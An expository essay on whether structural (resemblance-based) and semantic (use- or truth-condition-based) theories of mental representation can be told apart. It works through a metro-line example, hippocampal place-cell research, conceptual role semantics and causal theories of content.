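# Structural and semantic theories of mental representation: whether they can be told apart

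## What is the difference between matching the structure of things and having a meaning?

A mental representation is a part or state of a thinking system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. Cognitive scientists posit such states to explain how people, animals and machines deal with things outside themselves. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, gives the example of a cab coming down the street. Someone who sees the cab can hail it or get out of its way, and a popular explanation is that seeing it puts them in an inner state that is about the cab. It is harder to explain how an inner state can be about a cab.

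One kind of answer is that the inner state shares some of the form of what it represents, roughly as a map shares the form of a town. Aristotle expressed a similar idea when he compared perception to wax taking the imprint of a ring. Another kind of answer is that a state gets its meaning from what the system does with it, or from the conditions under which a thought containing it would be true, and that likeness is irrelevant. This contrast is hard to state precisely, so some vocabulary helps.

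Egan (2014) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the physical state or structure that has causal powers, from its content, which is what it means. For example, a pattern of firing in the visual cortex might be a vehicle whose content is that a cab is approaching. The distinction is useful because researchers can often identify a vehicle and trace its effects before they know what it represents, or whether it represents anything.

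A concept is a representation that can be part of many different thoughts. For example, someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use either in other thoughts ("Concepts," Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). *The Ontology of Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2007) contrasts the view that concepts are mental representations with a rival philosophical view, descending from the logician Gottlob Frege, that they are abstract constituents of what people think and exist outside anyone's mind. Questions about how a vehicle gets its content concern concepts in the mental sense.

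The last term, target, is the least familiar. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, introduces it with a chess program that is looking a few moves ahead. At one point the program needs a description of the position that those moves would produce. Cummins calls this position the program's target on that occasion. The program instead builds a description of a different position, a stalemate, and so it rejects a move on the ground that the move leads to stalemate. The description represents the stalemate position exactly, but the program is using it to deal with another position. Cummins defines error as this kind of mismatch between target and content. The function of that step in the program, together with the state of the game, fixes the target. The data structure has the same content whatever the program uses it for, and it would be correct if the target were the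 stalemate.

### A metro line, represented twice

Suppose a metro line has four stations, A, B, C and D, in that order. A strip of card with four marks in a row can represent it, with the leftmost mark standing for A, the next for B, and so on. The three sentences "A is next to B", "B is next to C" and "C is next to D" can also represent it.

The strip makes the whole order explicit. A reader can see at a glance that B lies between A and C, that A and D are the ends, and that a passenger going from A to D passes two stations. The sentences make only the three adjacencies explicit. To find out what lies between A and D, a reader has to link the sentences through the names they share. Larkin and Simon (1987) note more generally, in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, that diagrams typically display information that is only implicit in sentences, so a reader of the sentences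 has to compute it, sometimes with great effort. The work is trivial for four stations, but not for forty stations described by thirty-nine sentences in random order.

The sentences and the strip also differ in what they leave open. The three sentences allow a fifth station beyond D, or a loop on which trains run from D straight back to A. The strip, as passengers ordinarily read it, excludes both. Rescorla (2009), in *Predication and cartographic representation*, discusses this feature of maps as the Absence Intuition: if a map has a marker for mountains, a place on the map without the marker is a place without mountains. A sentence that ascribes a property to one thing does not generally mean that other things lack it, though a fourth sentence could close the gap by stating that the line has no other stations or adjacencies. Sentences can also leave a station's position open. "A is next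 to B" is complete without specifying where C is, whereas a mark for C on the strip must have a particular position.

The strip depends on conventions to represent the line, as the sentences do. LearnLab's *External representations* summarises Palmer's 1977 list of what goes into an external representation: a represented world, a representing world, the aspects of each that count, and the correspondence between them. For the strip, somebody has to settle that the marks stand for stations on this line and not for four houses in a street, that their order counts but their colour does not, that the gaps do not show distances, and which end is A. Even the exclusion of a fifth station depends on a convention, because a strip torn from a longer diagram would not exclude one. The sentences need conventions for the four names and for "is next to", and a convention that their order on the page does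 not matter.

The strip and the sentence differ in how they represent the relation between neighbouring stations. On the strip, the marks for A and B are next to each other, and that relation between the marks stands for the relation between the stations. In the sentence, a phrase stands for that relation. Three words separate the letters "A" and "B", just as they would in "A is far from B".

### Two families of theory

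Structural accounts begin from this feature of the strip. They hold that the content of a representation depends, at least in part, on a match between relations among vehicles and relations among things, so that neighbouring marks, for instance, go with neighbouring stations. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, reconstructs the reasoning behind the oldest versions. According to this reasoning, the mind can work only with ideas of cats, not with cats themselves, and it is hard to see how working with an idea could teach anyone about cats unless the idea were like a cat. Recent versions require representations to resemble things only in structure. Their standard example is the cognitive map in the hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation, where neural activity seems to mirror the layout of an animal's surroundings.

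The opposing theories have no settled name, so "semantic accounts" will do here. They ground content in use, or in conditions of truth and reference. In conceptual role semantics, a representation gets its meaning from its role in inference, perception and action or, in teleosemantics, from its biological or learned function. Other theorists appeal to reliable covariation. Physiologists, for example, call a structure in a frog's brain a motion detector because it fires when something moves in the frog's field of vision. On all of these views, the sentence "A is next to B" can describe a railway without resembling it. It is enough, for instance, that speakers use "A" for a certain station and that people who accept the sentence ride one stop from A to get to B.

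Cummins's earlier book lists four proposals about what representation consists in: similarity, covariance, adaptational role and functional role. The structural accounts descend from the similarity proposal. Cummins later gave a reason for grouping the other three together. In his 1996 book, in the chapters that begin with *More about Error*, he classes causal, adaptational and conceptual-role theories as use theories, because each identifies a representation's content with what the system applies it to when the application is correct. They differ over what makes an application correct.

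### Three questions that look like one

The question of whether structural and semantic accounts can be told apart may be about the format of representational vehicles, the source of their content, or whether an account of things comes before an account of thoughts about them. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Format is whether a vehicle is more like a map, more like a sentence, or like neither. Camp, in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, argues that format can't be determined from either the information represented or the physical marks. It depends on how a whole system of representation works: how users access and manipulate a representation, which other representations the system can generate, and what changes in the content when one element changes. Sliding one mark on the strip past its neighbour changes several adjacencies at once, whereas replacing one name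 in one sentence leaves the other two sentences as they were. Format also matters in the brain. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, point out that the retina's output already carries information about which object is in view, but in a form that later stages can't readily use without further processing.

None of this explains the source of content, that is, why a vehicle of any format means one thing and not another, or means anything at all. People often confuse explaining this with stating what each representation means. In his 1989 book, Cummins illustrates the difference with the logician Alfred Tarski's theory of truth, which shows how to specify a truth condition for every sentence of a language but is neutral about why any sentence has the condition it has. In the metro example, one can say that "A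 is next to B" is true just in case station A adjoins station B, and that the strip is accurate just in case the stations come in the order of the marks. Defenders of either family of theories can accept both statements and still disagree about what makes them correct.

The order of explanation is a more abstract question. Peacocke (2019), in *The primacy of metaphysics*, holds that a theory of thoughts about a domain never comes before an account of the domain itself; either the account of the domain comes first, or neither does. Peacocke's *What is involved in the primacy of metaphysics?* (2020) explains that one thing is prior to another when the correct account of what individuates the second has to mention the first, and not the reverse. The adjacency of stations seems to be an easy case, because an account of thinking that two stations are adjacent has to mention their adjacency, while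 an account of the adjacency mentions track and trains but no thoughts. The same order holds less clearly for a station's being pleasant, since an account of that may have to mention how the place strikes people. A use theorist about content could in principle accept or reject Peacocke's thesis. Peacocke counts use theories as compatible with it if they essentially involve a relation of reference, and as incompatible otherwise.

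A theorist can therefore give a structural answer about format and a semantic one about content, holding that the strip is map-like in format but that its marks stand for stations only because passengers and staff use them that way. The opposite combination is less familiar but coherent. If we take the three sentences and draw a line between any two names that occur in the same sentence, we get a chain, A to B to C to D, with the same shape as the metro line. Someone could hold that the names have their content partly because of that pattern, even though every vehicle is a sentence. Cummins observed in 1989 that if mental representations are symbols, representation cannot rest on similarity, because symbols do not resemble what they stand for. That is a good argument against resemblance between a single symbol and its object, but it does not exclude a match between the relations among many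 symbols and the relations among many things.

Having truth conditions does not set semantic representations apart from structural ones, because maps have conditions of correctness too. Maps carry information about how things are, and Camp thinks it plausible to assess them as true or false, though usually relative to a purpose. A clearer difference is that maps can be inaccurate to different degrees, whereas the sentence "A is next to C" is just false. A strip that swaps B and C still has the right stations at the ends and still puts B beside C, so it is less inaccurate than a strip in the order B, D, A, C, which gets every adjacency wrong. Even this contrast is not sharp, since, as Camp notes, people judge a whole book for accuracy at least as naturally as for truth.

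### Why generality and error are the tests

A theory of content has to account for two abilities of representations that are especially hard to explain. One is generality. A person with the concept of a station can apply it to stations they have never seen, including ones not yet built, and can combine it with other concepts in new ways. Martínez reports that many theorists adopt Gareth Evans's generality constraint, under which a system that can represent that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to represent *a* as G and *b* as F. For example, someone who can think that station A is crowded and that station C is closed can also think that station A is closed. Allowing only ten choices for each word, Margolis and Laurence estimate that people can understand at least 10<sup>20</sup> sentences of twenty words, about a billion times the number of neurons in a brain.

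The other ability is getting things wrong. Martínez shows why this is hard to explain, using a toy theory on which a representation means whatever causes it. If a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp both cause the same inner state, the state means "red wall, or white wall in red light", and the person fooled by the lamp has made no mistake. Correlation alone does not explain error either. Baker and colleagues imagine someone in prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches left for an object on the right. That person's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so the amount of information cannot explain why they are misrepresentations.

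Generality and error are both problems for a theory that simply equates content with whatever a vehicle happens to fit, or with whatever people happen to apply it to. A general representation has a content that extends past everything it has so far been applied to, and a mistaken one keeps its content while somebody applies it to the wrong thing. The strip with B and C swapped perfectly matches some other possible line, so a structural theorist has to explain why it is a bad map of this line and not a good map of that one. If every passenger misreads the strip in the same way for years, a use theorist has to explain why the misreading has not become what the marks mean.

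## How could a structural match give a representation its content?

The simplest structural account holds that a representation stands for whatever it resembles. On this account, a portrait of the Duke of Wellington is a portrait of him because it looks like him. Nelson Goodman gave the best-known objection in *Languages of Art* (1968). Resemblance is symmetric, so if the portrait resembles the Duke, the Duke resembles the portrait to the same degree. Representation is not symmetric, since the Duke does not represent the portrait. Goodman added that cars off the same assembly line are nearly identical, yet none of them is a picture of the others.

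Mental representation raises a further difficulty, because very little in a brain looks like what it supposedly represents. A pattern of neural firing that represents a red cab is not red and has no wheels. Structural theorists have a good answer, which is to compare relations instead of properties, but Goodman's objection is harder for them to answer.

### From resemblance to relations

The picture theory in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) is an early version of this idea. In a notebook entry from 1914, Wittgenstein compares a sentence to the dolls a Paris court used to reconstruct a car accident. Each doll stood for a person or thing, and the arrangement of the dolls showed how those people and things were positioned. He thought that sentences work in the same way. On this view, the fact that the names "A" and "B" stand on either side of "is next to" in "A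 is next to B" represents the two stations as neighbours. The phrase "is next to" does not itself name a relation.

If that is right, then in both the sentence and the strip of card, a relation among signs represents a relation among stations, though the strip puts all four stations into one arrangement.

But Wittgenstein's picture theory presupposes a correlation between the elements of a picture and objects in the world, and the arrangement of the elements does not supply it. The dolls, for example, show how the accident happened only to someone who knows which doll is the driver.

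The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman applied a similar idea to mental representation in *Second-order isomorphism of internal representations* (1970). They asked people to compare the shapes of fifteen American states, pair by pair, once from the names alone and once with outlines in view. The two sets of judgements largely agreed, so the relations among people's memories of the shapes seem to be much like the relations among the shapes. Shepard and Chipman proposed that the inner representation of a square should be more closely related to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash, though it need not itself be square.

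This is second-order resemblance, in which relations among the vehicles match relations among the things they represent, even if the vehicles share no properties with those things. Facchin's *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* gives the example of an ocean chart that shows depth by colour. One patch on the chart is darker than another when the water it stands for is deeper, though the patches themselves are not deep.

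### Structure-preserving maps

A "match" between relations can mean several things, and the differences affect what a representation is good for. Let *V* be a set of vehicles, here the marks a, b, c and d on the strip, and let *T* be a set of things, here the stations A, B, C and D. Let *R* be the relation of being next to each other on the strip, and *R\** the relation of being neighbouring stations. A function *f* from *V* to *T* is a structure-preserving map, or homomorphism, if for all *x* and *y* in *V*:

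if *x R y*, then *f(x) R\* f(y)*.

Take the *f* that sends a to A, b to B, c to C and d to D. Four marks make six pairs.

| Marks | Next to each other? | Stations | Neighbours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | yes | A, B | yes |
| b, c | yes | B, C | yes |
| c, d | yes | C, D | yes |
| a, c | no | A, C | no |
| b, d | no | B, D | no |
| a, d | no | A, D | no |

The first three rows show that *f* is a homomorphism. The last three show that neighbouring stations never correspond to marks that are apart, so the match also holds from stations to marks. Since *f* is also one-to-one and maps a mark to every station, it is an isomorphism.

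Suppose the operator opens a track from D straight back to A, which changes the answer in the bottom right cell to "yes". The map is still a homomorphism, because neighbouring marks still go to neighbouring stations, but it is no longer an isomorphism. A homomorphism can also send several vehicles to one thing. If the operator puts up two copies of the strip, eight marks go to four stations, and neighbouring marks on either copy still go to neighbouring stations.

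Real representations often fall short of even this. On a strip that swaps B and C, the neighbouring pairs of marks are a and c, c and b, and b and d, and only the middle pair corresponds to neighbouring stations. Structural theorists usually want to count such a strip as a partial match, so many adopt a weaker definition that goes back to the philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. As Facchin states it in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, some parts of the vehicle must correspond one-to-one to some parts of the target, and a relation among those parts of the vehicle must correspond to a relation among their counterparts in the target. The swapped strip qualifies because b and c are neighbours and so are stations B and C. The relation must stay the same throughout, so a map that showed some distances between cities by spacing and others by the darkness of the dots would not qualify.

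Goodman's objection still applies. If *f* is an isomorphism from the strip to the line, its inverse is an isomorphism from the line to the strip, yet the line does not represent the strip. A mere homomorphism may not be reversible, and it isn't when the line is a loop. But this doesn't explain why representation runs in only one direction, because the strip represented the line just as well before the loop opened, when the mapping was reversible.

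### Reasoning with a stand-in

A structural match lets people reason directly about a representation, in place of the thing it depicts, and draw conclusions about that thing. Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, holds that this is why structural representation matters.

Suppose a passenger wants to know how many stops there are between A and D. She first uses *f* to turn this into a question about how many marks lie between a and d. She then runs a finger along the strip and counts two, which requires no knowledge of railways. Finally, she uses *f* in reverse to conclude that the train stops at two stations, B and C, on the way.

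How much she can carry back depends on the kind of match. With an isomorphism for adjacency, she can carry back any conclusion stated purely in terms of adjacency, but not conclusions about distance, because the gaps between the marks need not be in proportion to distances along the track. If *f* is only a homomorphism, as on the loop, she can still conclude that there is a route from A to D through B and C. She can't conclude that this is the shortest route, and in fact it isn't, because A and D are now neighbours. She can infer that a relation missing from the strip is also missing from the line only if the match holds in both directions.

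Philosophers of science accept that such reasoning is useful whether or not they accept a structural theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* requires any adequate account to allow that reasoning about a representation can yield claims about its target, as when a doctor learns about a patient's bones from an X-ray. But *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* explains such reasoning by appeal to the user. In Contessa's view, a vehicle represents a target for someone who interprets the vehicle in terms of the target, and that interpretation licenses inferences that are valid but not always sound. A passenger with the swapped strip, for example, makes valid inferences but reaches some false conclusions.

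Swoyer also treats structural representation as a very broad category. He argues that it includes several kinds of mental representation as well as compositional accounts of semantics, on which the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Compositional theories fit naturally under his definitions because they map ways of combining words onto ways of combining meanings. But this means that a theory of meaning can contain a structure-preserving map without being a structural account of where content comes from.

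### From match to content

The passenger's reasoning works because the strip matches the line, but the match may not be what makes the strip about the line. Theorists who think mental content depends on structure give quite different accounts of what has to match what.

In his 1989 book, Cummins looked at how a computing system changes state. Facchin illustrates this with a shop's stock records. One state of the machine, *s*, corresponds to the goods in stock, and an input, *i*, corresponds to the goods sold. The machine then moves to a new state, *o* = *g(i, s)*. If *s* corresponds to forty items and *i* to three, *o* should correspond to thirty-seven. When all the machine's transitions match changes in the stock in this way, the machine simulates the shop, and Cummins held that this is why its states represent quantities of stock. The match is between the pattern of transitions and the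 pattern of changes in the stock, so a single state need not resemble anything.

By 1996 Cummins had come to think that the match held between an individual representation and what it represents. On this later view, a representation has its own structure and represents anything that shares that structure, whatever target the system applies it to.

O'Brien and Opie (2004) instead compared the things that a neural network sorts with the network's whole activation space, the space whose points are its possible patterns of activity. For example, a network with two units might respond to red with activity (0.9, 0.1), to orange with (0.8, 0.3) and to green with (0.1, 0.9). The red and orange points are about 0.22 apart, orange and green about 0.92, and red and green about 1.13, so the more two colours differ, the farther apart their points are. On this theory, the pattern (0.8, 0.3) gets its content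 from its place among the other patterns and would not have that content on its own. Facchin reads O'Brien and Opie as looking for a kind of content that can cause behaviour. Distances in activation space are a good candidate, because later stages of a network tend to respond similarly to nearby patterns.

Structural theories differ in how much of a representation's content they take the match to determine. On a strongly structuralist theory, such as Cummins's later view, the match alone determines what a vehicle represents. This makes content independent of use, but structural matches are very common, and most structural theorists now look for a further condition. On a moderately structuralist theory, the match determines only part of the content. Facchin describes a common version, in which a vehicle may represent a certain target because it carries information about the target or has the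 function of dealing with it, while the match determines how the vehicle represents the target as being. For example, a printed map is presumably about Tokyo because of what its makers and users do, and its internal arrangement determines where it shows the river.

A second moderate proposal restricts which matches count. Nicholas Shea's *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) argues that a match can help to constitute content only if the system uses it, and observes that in many cases nothing relies on a clear isomorphism. For example, the shades of grey in a photograph of a metro strip map might happen to match ticket sales, but passengers would not use that match to navigate.

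Moderate structuralists have a fairly simple answer to Goodman. The strip represents the line, rather than the other way round, because passengers use the strip to find their way along the line. A different use could in principle reverse the direction. If an inspector rode the whole line to work out the missing marks on a worn strip, it would not be absurd to say that the line was then representing the strip. Strong structuralists have to say something less natural, perhaps that the Duke has all the structure he needs to represent the portrait but is never used to do so. The moderate answer makes use part of a structural theory, which somewhat reduces the contrast with semantic accounts.

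Paweł Gładziejewski's version, now the most widely used, has four conditions, which Facchin sets out in both papers. The vehicle must be structurally similar to the target. The similarity must guide the system's action, so that a better match makes success more likely. The similarity must be able to guide action even while the target is not acting on the vehicle, as when someone in Buenos Aires plans a trip with a map of Tokyo. And the system must be able to detect errors, for instance when following the map keeps taking it to the wrong place. Facchin points out that Gładziejewski offers these conditions as an account of what makes something a representation, and that some of his followers add a separate theory of which content it has.

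This complicates reports of agreement. Artiga (2026) lists about a dozen works that defend some version of the view that exploiting structural correspondences makes a mechanism a clear case of representation. Artiga also quotes Gualtiero Piccinini's 2018 remark about "an emerging consensus" that representation in cognitive explanation is structural. But the list includes O'Brien and Opie, Shea and Swoyer, whose theories concern different things. There may be a consensus that structure matters to representation, but much less agreement that structure is the source of content.

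### The rat's map

The cognitive map in the hippocampus depends on place cells, neurons that each fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. The relation between cells that matters for the map is co-activation rather than physical position, since neighbouring cells may have fields at opposite ends of a room. When a rat runs from one place field into an overlapping one, the two cells fire close together in time, and on the usual account this strengthens the connections between them. Afterwards, activity in one cell tends to trigger activity in the other.

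Suppose four such cells have fields at four successive spots along a track. Cells 1 and 2 tend to activate each other, as do 2 and 3, and 3 and 4, but no other pairs do. The table for the metro strip also fits this case if "tends to activate" replaces "next to each other" and "near" replaces "neighbours". If the rat's brain can activate cell 1 while the rat sits still, activity may pass along the chain to cell 4, which would amount to working out a route before taking it.

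Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, looked for such sequences in four rats. They built an arena two metres square with 36 wells in the floor. Each rat alternated between searching for liquid chocolate at an unpredictable well and getting it at a Home well, whose location changed daily. The unpredictable wells did not recur in the first 19 trials of a day, so each trip Home in that period combined a start and a destination that the rat had not combined before. The rats took shorter paths to the Home well than to the unpredictable ones, which shows that they remembered where it was.

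Over two days, Pfeiffer and Foster recorded 103 to 250 active cells at a time. They used the cells' place fields to translate firing into locations, then applied this translation to brief bursts of activity while the rat stood still. In 2,028 of these bursts, the decoded location moved smoothly across the arena. These bursts lasted about a tenth of a second on average, and their paths were 40 to 199 centimetres long. They tested whether such paths would arise by chance by shuffling the cells' identities or their place fields, and all 2,028 bursts passed the test.

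When the rat was away from Home, the sequences were more likely to end at the Home well than anywhere else. They did not favour the well where the rat had last found unpredictable chocolate, and the bias moved when the Home well moved. The sequences also followed the path the rat was about to take more closely than the one it had just taken, even in the first 19 trials. A structure of nearby places, from which the rat can put together a new route, explains this result better than a memory of past journeys does, because the rat had not yet made those journeys.

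The link between sequence and choice is looser than this suggests. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory*, a modelling paper on the same task, notes that several sequences in different directions typically came before a trip Home. A review, *The hippocampus as a generative model*, describes another experiment in which replayed sequences did not correspond to the animal's next choice. They represented places that had been rewarded earlier or that the animal had not visited recently. The review suggests that replay may train the system for future behaviour without determining the immediate choice. Such training would still use the match, though more slowly than planning the next move would.

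More recently, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, studied sweeps, which are sequences in which the decoded position moves outward from the rat's location, several times a second as the rat travels. They used data from a maze of raised platforms where rats often have to move sideways or away from the goal, so the direction of movement and the direction of the goal often differ. Across 137,651 sweeps in five rats, the sweeps pointed towards the remembered goal more reliably than in the direction of movement. When Yu and colleagues controlled for distance to the goal, this bias was stronger before correct choices than before incorrect ones, but with only five rats the statistical support was modest (one-sided *P* = 0.03). Sweep direction did not predict which way the rat would move next.

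The result is not settled. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples*, a study of rats in an arena like Pfeiffer and Foster's, reports goal-related activity during rest but no moving, goal-oriented sequences of this kind. Yu and colleagues did find such sequences in a second task, so the difference is probably not just a peculiarity of their maze.

It is also unclear which relation the cells match. *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity* reports recordings from five rats in a space of four rooms, where the experimenters changed which doors the rats could pass through. The cells' activity reflected where the rat was in the whole space, not how the rooms connected. So *R\** may be nearness rather than ease of travel. The two relations coincide in an open arena but not when a locked door blocks the way, and Pfeiffer and Foster say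 that it remains unknown whether their sequences can find the best path around barriers.

### Has anyone observed a structural representation in a brain?

If structural representations are working parts of the brain, researchers should be able to find vehicles that meet Gładziejewski's conditions. Facchin argues that nobody has found any. He considers three candidates: the responses of single neurons, neural maps and activation spaces. Single neurons fail because there is no principled way to divide one neuron's response into parts that could correspond to parts of a target.

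Maps look more promising. The best-known is the strip of cortex where the areas for touch are arranged in roughly the same order as the body parts they serve. Facchin grants that the match is striking but doubts that the brain uses it. He cites an experiment that connected infrared sensors to this area in rats, sometimes in an order that matched the body's layout and sometimes not. All the rats eventually learned to tell infrared lights apart, but those with the orderly wiring learned faster, which seems to support the structural account a little more than he allows.

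This complaint doesn't apply to co-activation among place cells, because changing which cells activate which would change what the network does. Facchin objects that place cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events, so one cell corresponds to many things. A map can still be a map if one dot stands for both Paris and Rome, as long as its other dots are correct, but he doubts that anything counts as a map when nearly every dot stands for more than one place.

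This problem is serious if the vehicles' parts have to be single cells, but less so if they can be patterns across many cells. Yu and colleagues could locate a rat with a median error of about 13 centimetres from roughly a hundred place cells, whatever else those cells respond to. However, a decoder shows that experimenters can recover position if they already know where the rat was during training, whereas the structural account needs the rat's own brain to rely on the relations among the patterns. Pfeiffer and Foster cite experiments that come closer to showing this, in which electrical stimulation interrupted the bursts that carry the sequences and impaired rats' working memory. But such stimulation removes the whole burst, including any information that doesn't depend on its structure. A more direct test would scramble which place cells activate which while leaving each cell's place field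 intact. If the rat's brain uses the structural match to choose routes, the rat should still know where it is but start choosing worse routes.

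## How could use or truth conditions give a representation its content?

A passenger can learn something about a metro line from the sentence "A is next to B", although the sentence looks nothing like the line. To understand the sentence, she has to know what the line must be like for it to be true. In 1967 the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed that a theory of truth like Tarski's could serve as a theory of meaning for ordinary languages.

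### Truth conditions from parts

In a truth-conditional theory, some clauses state what the simple parts of a language refer to, and others state how the truth of a whole sentence depends on those references. For a small part of the metro language, four clauses are enough:

1. "A" refers to station A.
2. "B" refers to station B.
3. "is next to" is true of *x* and *y*, in that order, if and only if *x* adjoins *y*.
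4. A sentence that consists of a name, a relational phrase and another name is true if and only if the phrase is true of the things the two names refer to, in the same order.

By clause 4, "A is next to B" is true if and only if "is next to" is true of what "A" refers to and what "B" refers to. By clauses 1 and 2, "A" refers to station A and "B" refers to station B. By clause 3, "is next to" is true of them if and only if station A adjoins station B. So "A is next to B" is true if and only if station A adjoins station B.

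These clauses can give truth conditions for many sentences, although the result sounds trivial because it describes English in English. With two more clauses, for "C" and "D", a theorist can derive truth conditions for all sixteen sentences that have one of the four names on each side of the phrase. If we add that a sentence joining two others with "and" is true just when both are true, there is no longest sentence the clauses cover, because a speaker can always join on another. The philosophers Fodor and Lepore argue in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* that only compositionality, the dependence of a sentence's meaning on its parts and how they combine, explains these facts.

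Like Tarski's theory, the clauses describe content without explaining why the words have it. Suppose we change clause 1 so that "A" refers to station D. We can still derive a truth condition for "A is next to B", which is now true if and only if station D adjoins station B. The new clauses are correct for a possible language, but not for the one the passengers speak. Some fact about the passengers must make the new clauses incorrect for their language, and neither set of clauses mentions passengers. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, calls the search for such facts metaphysical semantics and the writing of the clauses linguistic semantics.

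### Meaning as a role in inference

According to conceptual role semantics, the relevant facts are about what people do with a representation, above all which inferences they make with it. The standard example is "and", which has an introduction rule and two elimination rules:

- from *p* and *q*, infer "*p* and *q*";
- from "*p* and *q*", infer *p*;
- from "*p* and *q*", infer *q*.

Peacocke called inferences like these primitively compelling, meaning roughly that thinkers find them compelling without working them out from anything else. On this view, anyone whose symbol has this role means "and" by it, whatever the symbol looks like.

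The rules also determine a truth condition, provided they never lead from truth to falsehood. The introduction rule makes "*p* and *q*" true whenever *p* and *q* are both true, and the elimination rules make it true only when both are. This is the clause for "and" that the truth-conditional theory simply stated.

A role in inference gives a word meaning only if the role is coherent. The logician Arthur Prior showed the problem by inventing a word, "tonk", with two rules: from *p* one may infer "*p* tonk *q*", and from "*p* tonk *q*" one may infer *q*. Someone who followed these rules could go from "A is next to B" to any conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the usual reply, that the rules for a new word must not let speakers derive conclusions in the old vocabulary that they couldn't derive before. This excludes "tonk" but not "and". Truth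 conditions exclude "tonk" too, because if *p* is true and *q* is false, the first rule would require "*p* tonk *q*" to be true and the second would require it to be false.

For mental representations, the rules can't be instructions that someone has to understand, because the theory is meant to explain understanding. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) treats the rules as causal tendencies. Suppose a system stores the formula FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. The arrow means "if ... then" when, for example, adding FELIX IS A CAT tends to make the system write FELIX IS AN ANIMAL, and adding FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL tends to make it write FELIX IS NOT A CAT. Conceptual role leaves out the arrow's other causes and effects, such as how long the system takes to draw the conclusion.

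Roles also help explain differences that can't be explained by reference alone. "Table salt" and "sodium chloride" refer to the same stuff, yet someone can accept that table salt dissolves and doubt that sodium chloride does, because the two expressions have different roles in that person's thinking. Block adds that students of Newtonian mechanics learn "force" and "mass" by using the words together to solve problems, not from definitions in other terms. The meaning of each word therefore plausibly depends on its connections with the other.

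"Metal" is a harder case. A child might infer that something metal is hard and shiny, while a chemist might infer that it conducts electricity. They still seem to mean the same thing by the word, and when the child learns that mercury is a metal, she seems to learn something about metals rather than give the word a new meaning. But an astronomer who calls oxygen a metal is using the word in another sense, since astronomers apply it to every element heavier than helium. A role theorist has to explain why the astronomer's unusual inferences affect the meaning and the child's do not. No short list of rules does this as neatly as the three rules for "and". Block uses the example of "tiger" to ask whether two people have different concepts if only one of them infers "dangerous" from it, and whether the answer is the same if they differ over "animal".

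### Information and covariation

Causal theorists hold that a child and a chemist mean the same thing by a word like "metal" because metals stand in the same sort of causal relation to both of their mental representations. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper helped to start this approach, argued for it with the example of a photograph, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* retells. Judy and Trudy are identical twins, so a photograph of Judy looks just as much like Trudy. It is a photograph of Judy because she played the right part in causing it.

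In the simplest version, a vehicle represents metal if it covaries with metal, meaning that it tends to occur when metal is present and not otherwise. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, compares concepts to indicators, such as an airport security door that beeps when someone carries metal through it. There is much more processing between a metal spoon and a person's thought of metal than between the spoon and the beep, but on this view the basic relation is the same.

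Fred Dretske precisely defined what it is for a signal to carry information in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if the probability that *s* is *F* is 1 given *r* and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that knowledge alone. If one in fifty of a metal detector's beeps occurs without metal, the probability of metal given a beep is 0.98, so the beep does not carry the information that metal is present.

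This seems too strict, but Dretske required it because he thought that if one signal carries the information that a second has occurred, and the second carries the information that metal is present, then the first should carry that information too. A lower threshold would break this principle. Suppose a message passes through ten links, each of which is right 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and never cancel, the whole chain is right only about 82 per cent of the time (0.98<sup>10</sup>). Each link would meet a threshold of 0.95, but the whole chain would not.

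Even a perfect signal carries too much information to have one definite content. If a metal detector's beep guarantees that there is metal in the doorway, it also guarantees that there is a physical object there. Dretske answered, roughly, that a representation's content is among the most specific information it carries. Fodor's causal theory instead requires the representation to depend by law on the property it represents, so that it responds to metal and not to objects in general. But the beep also carries information about the current in the detector's coils. So a causal theorist has to explain why thoughts of metal are about metal and not about nerve signals closer to the brain. False alarms raise the disjunction problem of how to exclude the causes of mistakes from a representation's content.

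Inference can still play a role in a causal theory. A chemist may need several tests and a good deal of theory to recognise sodium as a metal. Rupert (2008), in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, argues that such inferences can help connect a vehicle to what it represents without being part of its content, like the coils in the security door. On this view, "table salt" and "sodium chloride" go with two mental vehicles that have the same content, and the vehicles' different causal roles explain why someone can accept a sentence containing one term but doubt the same sentence with the other. That seems right for a single person. But we also want to say that many people make the same mistake about salt, which requires matching vehicles across people. Rupert admits that this is difficult because causal networks and brains differ so much from person to person.

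Causal theories have the most trouble with words like "and", which role theories handle best. The word "metal" can covary with metals, but nothing in the world seems to cause "and" in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) mentions "of", "quickly" and "unless" as further problem cases. A causal theorist might therefore need a separate account of such words.

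### Function and the consumer

Causal theorists need a way to separate the causes that determine a representation's content from its other causes, and teleosemanticists use function to do this. An item's function, in this sense, is the effect that explains why natural selection or learning preserved items of its kind. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so only pumping is its function. An item can have a function that it fails to perform, as a diseased heart does.

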